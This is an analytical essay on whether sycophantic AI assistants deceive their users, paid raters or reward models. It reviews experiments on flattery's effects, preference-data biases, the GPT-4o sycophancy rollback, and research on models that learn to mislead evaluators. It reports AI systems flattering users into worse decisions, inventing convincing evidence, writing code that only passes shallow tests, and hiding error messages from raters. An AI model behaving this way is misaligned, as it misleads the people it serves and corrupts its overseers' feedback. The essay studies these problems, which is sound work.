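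Fallis and Lewis use white lies to argue against the harm clause. By this result, a lie that changes what someone does in a two-state case can help them only if one of Sobel's assumptions fails. Sobel mentions two kinds of helpful deception. A doctor may hide the details of a terminal illness to spare a patient pain. Here the patient's beliefs matter to them directly. Or someone may deceive a person to stop them from doing something self-destructive. Here the person's choices don't serve the interests the deceiver judges them by. The insurer's drinkers fit the second description if they choose by how much they enjoy drinking and the insurer counts years of life. The white lie is a good reason to leave harm out of the definition, but anyone who calls it helpful has already taken a side on what the receiver's payoff should be.

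### What the harm clause still does

Even if harm is not part of deception, it helps determine which deceptions wrong someone and which ones a law should forbid. According to Sobel, the US Federal Trade Commission calls a practice deceptive only if it misleads consumers, judged from the standpoint of a consumer who acts reasonably, and has a material impact on them. Sobel calls a practice that meets these conditions "damaging." He thinks the Commission is sensible to include damage, because its guidelines exist to protect consumers and promote efficient outcomes.

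Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act treats deception and harm as separate conditions, so an assistant could deceive someone without breaching it. The provision covers AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", among others, but prohibits them only if they also materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This distortion must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

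The owner who loses their savings comes closest to meeting these conditions, because the praise changed their decision and the loss is serious. A lawyer would still have to show that the assistant's flattery counts as a deceptive technique under the Act, and that is uncertain if the flattery was an unplanned result of training on ratings. The owner who would have launched anyway has no case, because the praise did not change their decision.

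But a person can be wronged without being harmed in this way. Neither that owner nor a drinker who asked for the real figures can show a loss, but both can complain that the assistant did not give them what they asked for.

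## Whether approval and welfare come apart

The plan game assumes that users can approve of an answer that is bad for them. If real users who approve of sycophantic answers also benefit from them, the harm clause yields the same result whether the payoff is stated preferences or interests, and the choice hardly matters. In one case, Liang and colleagues' shoppers approved of answers that were bad for them, but their assistant made false claims about products, and most flattery is vaguer.

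Other researchers have compared sycophantic assistants with less agreeable ones, and several measured both users' ratings and another outcome. These outcomes included how users treated other people, how they felt, how well they made decisions or did their work, and how accurate their beliefs were. Some of these are much better measures of a user's welfare than others.

### Conduct toward other people

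The best-known evidence that approval and outcomes diverge comes from three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the person in each story to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either affirmed the person's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

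Participants then rated the reply and said whether they would return for similar advice. They also said how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
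|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to make amends. The effect on willingness was smallest for real conflicts, at about 10%. Of participants' messages to the other person, 75% contained an apology or an admission of fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

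An apology mainly benefits the person who is apologised to. Someone who doesn't apologise may lose a friend, or may get out of a friendship that wasn't worth keeping, and Cheng and colleagues did not follow the relationships to find out which. Willingness to apologise is therefore a poor measure of the welfare of the person who received the AI's answer. It would be a better measure for participants who had said beforehand that they wanted to save the relationship.

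People who feel they are in the right can be mistaken. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict provides a standard, and sycophantic replies moved people away from it. Nobody judged who was right in the real conflicts. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recall step deliberately asked for ambiguous situations, so some participants may have been correct to think they had done nothing wrong.

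The experiments also had no neutral assistant, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The differences could therefore come from flattery that made people stubborn, criticism that made them contrite, or both. This matters less for the harm clause, at least in the imagined conflicts, because Skyrms's baseline is a receiver who knows the true state. If the forum was right, the disapproving reply revealed that state. But the comparison can't show whether people would have been better off asking nobody, which Cheng and colleagues suggest is possible.

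Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral assistant, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,099 people used either this assistant or a sycophantic one to consider conflicts. After a single conversation, those who used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologise. But it suggests that part of the earlier difference may have come from criticism, and not only from flattery.

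How much this matters depends on how often assistants affirm people who are in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and report that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but don't specify whether this is a percentage increase or a difference in percentage points. For general requests for advice, the human rate was 39% and the models' rate was 48% higher, which would be about 58% as a percentage increase or 87% as a difference in points. The article's chart labels each model's result with the difference from the human baseline. On posts where the forum had found the writer to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the writer in 51% of cases and the human baseline was 0%, so that difference can only be in percentage points. The headline figure is therefore more likely to be in percentage points too.

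The rate covers only replies that took an explicit position, which the median model did for 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. The human replies were also a select group because, according to the preprint, Cheng and colleagues used top-voted Reddit responses and advice from professional columnists.

### Feelings over three weeks

One conversation may be too short to affect how someone's life is going. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, randomly assigned to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no assistant. People with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters such as relationships and everyday habits. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could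 do harm.

Users approved of the sycophantic assistant throughout. Compared with users of the other two assistants, they felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. In a separate test, most people also chose it over the alternatives.

The clearest drawback of the sycophantic assistant was lower satisfaction with real-world social interactions. Its users rated their satisfaction at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral assistant. The effect is small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered the measure as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a difference in a main outcome would be.

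Three of the four main outcomes did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral assistants: how understood people felt by other humans, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves above the average person. The fourth outcome was whom they preferred to ask for personal advice. On average, people still preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker with the sycophantic assistant. The researchers also found no difference in the time people spent with others or in their general emotional wellbeing.

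A hedonist would look first at emotional wellbeing. The sycophantic assistant made people feel better after each conversation, but their wellbeing didn't measurably improve over three weeks. On that evidence, flattery did its users little good or harm, so a hedonist would have no strong reason to reject their approval of it.

Satisfaction with other people is plausibly part of welfare on most theories, but a lower rating is hard to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues think people compared their friends with an assistant that made them feel understood without any effort. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the assistant. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and in a statistical analysis this narrowing accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. However, nobody randomly assigned the size of the gap, and people who were unhappy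 with their friends for other reasons might also have felt less understood by them.

If the explanation is right, the friendships may not have changed, and users may have judged the same friends by a higher standard. This resembles the case of the writer who learns to prefer praise, because an assistant that changes people's standards also changes how they rate their own welfare. A hedonist would still count their lower satisfaction as a loss. Someone who values the friendship itself would want to know whether it had deteriorated, and time spent together is only a rough measure of that.

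The comparison shows that the two assistants affected satisfaction differently, but not whether flattery lowered it or the neutral assistant raised it. People without an assistant can't serve as a baseline because they completed surveys only at the start and the end, while the satisfaction questions were in the surveys during the three weeks.

### Decisions and finished work

The plan game measures welfare by the results of the user's decision. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) comes closest to this in an experiment with 1,510 people. Each participant faced 10 of 30 decisions, many of which affected their earnings. In one, they estimated a taxpayer's total bill and received a bonus if they were within $500. In another, they divided money between a savings account and a real investment fund.

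Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others first talked to either a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary consumer products or a version told to help them feel confident in their leaning. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the second version.

In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot still reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. The more sycophantic version reduced errors by less, although the difference between the two was not always statistically significant.

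Approval went in the same direction as accuracy. On five-point scales, users rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a difference of borderline statistical significance. These effects are tiny, but they are the opposite of those assumed in the plan game. A developer training on these ratings would have had a slight reason to make the chatbot less sycophantic.

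Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether the chatbot pushed people further towards their first inclination. For each task, they compared people who leaned towards a higher answer with people who leaned towards a lower one. The ordinary chatbot moved those leaning higher down by 0.113 standard deviations and those leaning lower up by 0.103, which narrowed the gap by 0.216. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect on the gap. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen it.

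A change of mind isn't a benefit in itself, though. If a person meant to give half of $3 to a stranger and ends up giving less, the experiment has no standard for judging whether the new decision is better or worse. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that users became more certain they had chosen well in decisions like this. But the more sycophantic version raised certainty more than the ordinary one and did less to improve accuracy where accuracy was measurable, so certainty is weak evidence that a decision was good.

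Bonuses for correct answers are a better measure of the receiver's welfare than certainty or willingness to apologise, because the money goes to the person who took the advice. But the measure is narrow, since the conversations lasted about three minutes, the sums were small, and few tasks touched on anything participants were proud of. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more damage when a person's identity or self-image is involved, as with someone who hopes to open a restaurant.

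Naveed and Fain studied people's own writing, which is often a source of pride. They asked 198 people to write two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and then to revise them with feedback from one of four versions of an assistant. Another 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions. The table compares the versions. Its first column comes from a separate test in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

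| Assistant | Correct answers under pressure | Average gain in writing score (0–5 scale) | Discussions in which the user's opinion changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | 0.337 | 36.1% |
| Default | 59.6% | 0.285 | 37.7% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.316 | 35.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.239 | 38.9% |

The assistants differed widely in how well they held to a correct answer, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality. After adjusting for how well people wrote to begin with, Naveed and Fain estimated the accuracy-first assistant's advantage over the default at 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.18. This rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, since 0.18 points is more than half of the average improvement from all four assistants.

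The satisfaction ratings come from the policy discussions, where users rated the accuracy-first assistant 0.47 to 0.64 points lower than the others on a five-point scale. The writing scores come from different people doing a different task, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone was less satisfied with an assistant that served them equally well. No one sent the emails, either; an AI model graded them using a scoring guide for an English test. Whether the writer got a refund for the headphones would have been a more direct measure of how the writer fared.

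Together, the ratings suggest that approval doesn't simply rise with sycophancy. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, users preferred affirmation to disapproval, and the sycophantic assistant in the live chats endorsed people about as often as commercial products did. Naveed and Fain found that users preferred the default assistant to one that put accuracy first, but found no significant advantage for the two more sycophantic than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight disadvantage and suggest that existing products may already provide about as much validation as users want. If so, approval is most likely to mislead a developer deciding whether to make an ordinary assistant more candid, and it offers less reason to make the assistant more flattering.

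### Accuracy of belief

A user's belief can become less accurate even when none of the assistant's answers is false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this can happen to a user who reasons well. The user proposes a hypothesis, and the assistant replies with examples that fit it. The user mistakes these for a fair sample of the evidence and becomes more confident in the hypothesis.

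Suppose a user is trying to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers. The user thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and a 40% chance that it is just "even numbers", which is correct. Under the first rule every example goes up by two, and under the second only a fifth of examples do. The user proposes the first rule, and the assistant offers an example that fits, such as 8-10-12. Bayes' rule then gives

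P(first rule | example) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.88

Another example of the same kind raises this to 0.97. An assistant that drew its examples from the correct rule would have had an 80% chance of refuting the user's guess straight away.

Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average, such conversations leave users exactly where they started, provided that users propose each hypothesis as often as they believe it. In the example, 60% of users propose the first rule and move to 0.88. The other 40% propose "even numbers" and get examples of that. A fifth of those examples happen to go up by two, which also moves the user to 0.88, and the rest move the user to 0. The average is

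0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.6

Many individuals have become confident in a mistake, while as a group they have learned nothing.

They then tested the idea on 557 people, using this rule and the starting sequence 2-4-6. Participants stated a hypothesis in each of three rounds and received a new sequence from an assistant between rounds. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. The rate was 14.1% with an assistant told to offer counterexamples, 8.4% with one told to confirm the user's guess, and lowest, at 5.9%, with the default assistant.

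Users did significantly worse with the default assistant than with random sequences, and slightly but significantly worse than with counterexamples. Batista and Griffiths had also predicted that users would do better with counterexamples than with confirming examples, but that difference was not significant. In a fifth group, the assistant praised users enthusiastically but had no instructions about which examples to choose. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone didn't produce the lowest rate. Similarly, in the conversations Conlon and Schwardmann studied, the balance of arguments predicted changes in users' decisions better than flattering language did.

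Batista and Griffiths report that the default assistant inflated people's confidence about as much as deliberately sycophantic ones. But they did not measure approval of the assistant, which is different from confidence in a rule, so their result concerns only welfare. The participants also had little at stake. They received $1.10 for about five minutes' work, and finding the rule mattered to them only if they wanted to solve the puzzle.

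According to Naveed and Fain, Bo and colleagues (2026) found that a sycophantic assistant could make it harder for novices to correct misconceptions in a technical task. Accuracy is a reasonable measure of welfare there, because someone who asks for help with a technical problem presumably wants to solve it.

Political attitudes are less suitable for testing whether approval and welfare diverge. Batista and Griffiths describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic assistant made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also saw themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards, and rated the sycophantic responses higher in quality. Conlon and Schwardmann add that the study covered four highly polarised issues, and that standard models had no effect on attitudes, while explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic versions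 sometimes did.

An attitude can become more extreme without becoming less accurate or making anyone worse off. An inflated view of one's own intelligence is more clearly an error, at least for some people, but it may be pleasant. It may also fade or depend on the topic. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the sycophantic assistant did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person, although they discussed personal problems rather than politics.

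The policy discussions run by Naveed and Fain are similarly hard to score. They covered content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Users changed their opinions about equally often with all four assistants. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.6% of those with the default, though the overall difference among the four was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. Without an agreed answer on a question like the four-day week, nobody can tell whether lower confidence means that users recognised the limits of what they knew or that the assistant made them doubt a sound opinion.

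### A study that could settle it

None of these experiments asked participants in advance what they hoped to get from the advice. A better study would recruit people facing a real decision, such as whether to leave a job or how to handle a quarrel with a sister. Before using an assistant, each would write down two or three results they wanted and rate how much each mattered. The restaurant owner might list still being open after a year and having six months of savings left. Someone else might rank apologising to their sister first, and their willingness to apologise would then be a fair measure of how well the advice had served them.

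Researchers would then randomly assign people to an ordinary assistant, an equally warm but more candid one, or no assistant. Equal warmth would keep the assistant's manner from affecting the ratings, as it may have for Naveed and Fain. The group without an assistant would show whether flattering advice is worse than no advice. This design also avoids much of the ethical problem of letting participants suffer real losses, because nobody would get more flattery than from a product they could already use.

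Users would rate each answer when they read it. A year later, someone who didn't know which assistant each user had used would check the results that user had chosen, using bank statements or lease records where possible. Users would also rate the original answers again and say whether they still cared about the same things. The researchers could then compare approval, welfare by each person's own standard, and informed preference in the same people.

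The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

To detect a difference of 0.20, the size of the effect on social satisfaction, the researchers would need 392 people per group, or 1,176 across three groups. If a third dropped out over the year, they would have to recruit about 1,760. They would need four times as many people to detect a difference of 0.10, and at least that many before they could treat a null result as good evidence that flattery does no harm worth worrying about.

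The researchers should also look at the people who gave the ordinary assistant its highest ratings, because flattery could help most people slightly and ruin a few, which an average might not show. If those people did as well, by the measures they chose themselves, as similar people who used the candid assistant, approval would be a reasonable substitute for welfare in most cases. If they did worse, and had rated the assistant highly because it told them a weak plan was strong, real users would be in the same position as the restaurant owner in the plan game.

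## Who the receiver is

Following users for a year would show how an assistant's answers affected them, but it assumes that the user is the receiver. That assumption held in the plan game, where one person read the answer, rated it and lived with the result. In practice, paid raters and a reward model often shape the assistant before any user sees it. Acting on the advice may also affect people other than the user, such as a sister who lends money for the restaurant.

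The table treats each party in turn as the receiver of the praise for a flawed plan. Figures in brackets show what the party would have got from criticism. The developer pays the rater a fixed fee per comparison. The owner wanted a restaurant that would last, and rates the answer a year later by its results. With a revised plan, the owner could have repaid the sister.

| Party | Approval | Welfare | Harm clause, by approval | Harm clause, by welfare |
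|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rater | 9 (4) | Fixed fee (same fee) | Not met | Not met |
| Reward model | 9 (4), as a predicted rating | None | Not met | Does not apply |
| User during the conversation | 9 (4) | No outcome yet | Not met | Too early to say |
| Same user a year later | 0 (7) | 0 (7) | Met | Met |
| Sister who lent money | None | Loses the loan (gets it back) | Does not apply | Worse off, but not a receiver |

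The two rows for the user describe the same person and the same answer, so some of the difference between approval and welfare comes from when the user is asked.

Skyrms's framework covers bacteria, so it can also cover a reward model, which takes in an answer and responds with a score. *AI Deception* also explicitly allows for AI systems that mislead other AI systems. But a reward model is an odd receiver because nothing goes well or badly for it. The closest thing it has to a payoff is how closely its scores match the raters' choices, and by that measure, giving false praise a 9 is a success.

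### A rater with nothing at stake

The praise misleads the rater as much as it would mislead the user, if both know how many assistants flatter. The rater gives the answer a 9, which benefits the assistant. But the rater loses nothing, because the fee is the same either way and the restaurant belongs to someone else. The harm clause in Skyrms's definition is not met, whether the rater's payoff is approval or welfare. By that definition the assistant has not deceived the rater, even though it learned to flatter from ratings like this one.

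When the trained assistant praises a real user's plan, the user is misled and loses 7 points of welfare, but the condition that the sender benefits may not be met. If the developer has finished training and doesn't collect users' ratings, the assistant gains nothing from this answer. The benefit then comes from the rater, who loses nothing, while the loss falls on the user. Fireflies don't raise this problem, because the female eats the same male that her signal misled.

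The obvious fix is to count the reward that similar answers earned during training as the sender's benefit. Kenton and colleagues already measure benefit by training reward, and Artiga and Paternotte explain a deceptive trait by the effects that caused it to exist. If the user's payoff is their welfare, the praise then deceives the user, even though the benefit came from a rater the user never met.

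Informed preference gives a less clear result for raters, because it depends on why they took the job. A rater who wanted to make assistants better would wish they had chosen the criticism once they learned about the flaw, while one who only wanted the fee wouldn't care. Whether the model deceived its raters would then depend on how conscientious they were, which seems to have little to do with the model.

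### What raters reward

All of this assumes that raters reward agreeable answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this. It used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views, and a statistical model predicted the workers' choices from those features. It was right on 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

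No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, all else equal. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. The workers also favoured truthful answers.

Six points is a small preference, but training can magnify it. Reward models commonly assume that

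P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If raters choose the agreeable answer 56% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.56 / 0.44), or about 0.24. In a common form of RLHF, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(reward advantage / k), where k sets how closely the developer holds the assistant to its original behaviour. With k at 0.1, the odds rise about elevenfold, so an assistant that agreed half the time would agree about 92% of the time. This calculation applies only when the answers are otherwise equal. If the candid answer is also more truthful, and truthfulness earns the same reward advantage, the two effects cancel.

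Sharma and colleagues also gathered 266 misconceptions and tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 assistant. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher in 45% of cases. Crowd-workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, and they couldn't look anything up. Some may have shared the mistake, but the answers were not written to please them.

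Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some kinds rose. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a condition that could explain such differences, which is that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers agree with a false premise. If 5 of the 10 best-scoring answers agree, selecting from those ten raises the rate from 20% to 50%, but if only one does, the rate falls to 10%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, interprets the result as showing that the direction of the change depends on bias in the comparisons, not that RLHF always makes models more sycophantic.

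Researchers at Meta looked for that bias in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer challenged or endorsed it. They then calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The table gives this gap in percentage points for three datasets.

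| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers asked to imagine they were the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users who compared answers to their own prompts | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and the most common result in all three datasets was a tie. The preference is often strongest where agreement is warranted, as with valid factual claims. These findings count against the simple explanation that models learn flattery because people reward it. However, a model could still learn the wrong lesson from good ratings if it associates reward with agreeing in general rather than with agreeing when the user is right.

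The exception is Chatbot Arena's gap of 23.4 points for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Those voters were judging answers to prompts they had sent themselves, while the HH-RLHF workers were pretending. The gap in Chatbot Arena also grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points as the claims became more consequential, but in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Perhaps people want validation more when the quarrel is their own. This is only a guess, because the datasets also differ in their users, claims and the models that wrote the answers. It is still a reason not to treat paid raters' choices as a sample of what users would choose.

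A rater's choice may not express much of a preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped their choices. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. If a rater will accept the text they rejected, it is hard to say that either text gave them a higher payoff. Wu also found that halving the reward signal would require corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, and that the usual accuracy measure would barely change.

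Some developers use AI judges in place of human raters, in which case the judge rewarding the answer has no welfare to lose. The Meta researchers asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One set of rules rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each of 20 such values, the researchers trained a small model under rules that emphasised the value and under rules that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and 20 values chosen at random produced changes in both directions.

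### Raters who cannot see the error

A rater might choose false praise for two reasons. They may know about the flaw and like the kinder answer anyway, in which case the praise can deceive only the later user. Or they may want the correct answer but fail to recognise it. More time, better tools or more expertise would help the second kind of rater but not the first.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied raters who wanted the correct answer. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Raters had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but raters judged their outputs correct more often, including when the outputs were wrong.

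| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests evaluators ran.

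Wen and colleagues paid these evaluators $3 for each correct judgement and $1.50 for each incorrect one, so accepting a wrong answer cost an evaluator $1.50. In the first row of the table, this lowers average pay by about 36 cents per wrong answer. This loss meets the harm clause, which would not have been met if the evaluators had received a flat fee, even though the same answers would have misled the same people. A developer could therefore change whether its model counts as deceiving raters by changing how it pays them.

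In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model didn't see the passages at all. Because the model usually lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing. When they supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

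They repeated only the setting with the general reward model, not the human evaluations. They also found that the newer model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy even with the shortened passages, so the missing text isn't the whole explanation. Still, the criticism is serious enough to make the percentages in the table poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. The percentages are better evidence about the narrower case where whoever gives the reward can't check the facts.

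Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed that case mathematically. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. A rater who sees no error doesn't know whether the assistant left the computer alone or botched the installation and hid the evidence. Suppose an untouched computer is worth 0 and a botched installation −5, and the rater thinks the first is 80% likely. The rater then values the clean record at

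0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1

A visible error would have scored −5, so hiding it earns the assistant 4 points. Lang and colleagues define the rater's overestimation error as

max(0, value as it looks to the rater − true value)

which here is −1 − (−5) = 4. An assistant that increases this error to look better than it is shows what they call deceptive inflation. It may also do what they call overjustification, which means paying a real cost to make a good impression, for instance by filling its output with needlessly detailed logs. They prove that if what the rater sees depends on the true state in a fixed way, and training on the rater's choices produces an assistant that is worse than the best possible one, then that assistant does at least one of the two.

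The rater in this model wants exactly what the user wants and doesn't enjoy being flattered. The problem comes entirely from what the rater can't see. It would disappear if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew precisely how the assistant behaved, but Lang and colleagues call that unrealistic. In their definition of deceptive inflation, the rater is the person who overestimates, and doesn't have to lose anything.

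*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulated marketplace. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers got the top rating, a 48% increase. The answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with selected true statements. Evaluators could have liked this language or been misled by it, and the ratings alone don't show which. To find out, researchers could show the same evaluators the missing facts and ask them to rate the answers again.

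### When users do the rating

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has already happened in production systems. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they think differs in important ways from feedback from paid annotators.

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward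 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training on users' thumbs-up ratings is much closer to the plan game than training with paid raters is. The user who gives the rating asked the question, read the answer and may act on it. Approval, benefit and any later loss can involve the same person, so Skyrms's three conditions can apply to a single exchange. For example, an owner who rated the praise highly and then lost their savings would have helped to train the model that misled them.

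Before the release, OpenAI had tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In effect, the company was also a receiver, because it wrongly took users' approval as a sign that the model was good for them.

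By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. User feedback therefore helped expose the problem as well as cause it. People who click a button after one pleasant answer may feel differently after several days of such answers, or the complaints may have come from other users.

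OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This in effect changes the receiver from the user during the conversation to the same user later, much as hindsight ratings do, and has similar limits.

The episode is weaker evidence about harm than its fame suggests. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, it had made several changes at once, and it published no measurements of what happened to people who followed the model's advice. The accounts establish that a developer can ship a more sycophantic model with users' approval, but not how many of those users ended up worse off.

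### People who never read the answer

The praise badly hurts the sister in the first table, but Skyrms's definition covers only the receiver's losses. If she never hears about the praise, it hasn't misled her, and her loss doesn't count. The person who would have received an apology in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues is in the same position.

She may hear about it indirectly, though. Suppose the owner honestly tells her that an AI assistant reviewed the plan and liked it. If she knows as much about assistants as the owner does, her probability that the plan is sound rises to 2/3, and she lends the money. The assistant's signal has reached her secondhand, misled her, and left her worse off. It seems reasonable to call her a receiver and say the assistant's praise deceived her, provided that its benefit can come from training.

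It is simpler to decide whether the answer deceived the people it reached, and to treat damage to others as a separate wrong, than to extend the harm clause to everyone the answer affects. Other people can gain when a restaurant fails. The café across the road may earn more, for example. If those gains cancelled the restaurant owner's losses, whether the assistant had deceived the owner would depend on the café's sales. Counting only losses would avoid that, but almost any decision leaves somebody worse off, so the clause would exclude very little. A developer deciding whether an assistant should encourage someone to cut off their brother ought to care about the brother even if nobody has deceived him.

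### Choosing a receiver for a purpose

Each of these parties receives something, so no experiment can show which one is the real receiver. The choice depends on what the definition will be used for.

A developer who wants to know why a model flatters should treat whoever supplied the reward as the receiver, whether or not the flattery harmed them. If harm were required, a model whose raters earn a flat fee would not count as sycophantic, because flattery doesn't change their pay. To find out what to fix, the developer can tell raters about the flaw in an answer and see whether they score it lower. If they do, better information should help. If they don't, the developer needs to change the instructions or the reward. With an AI judge, the equivalent is to change the grading rules and train the model again.

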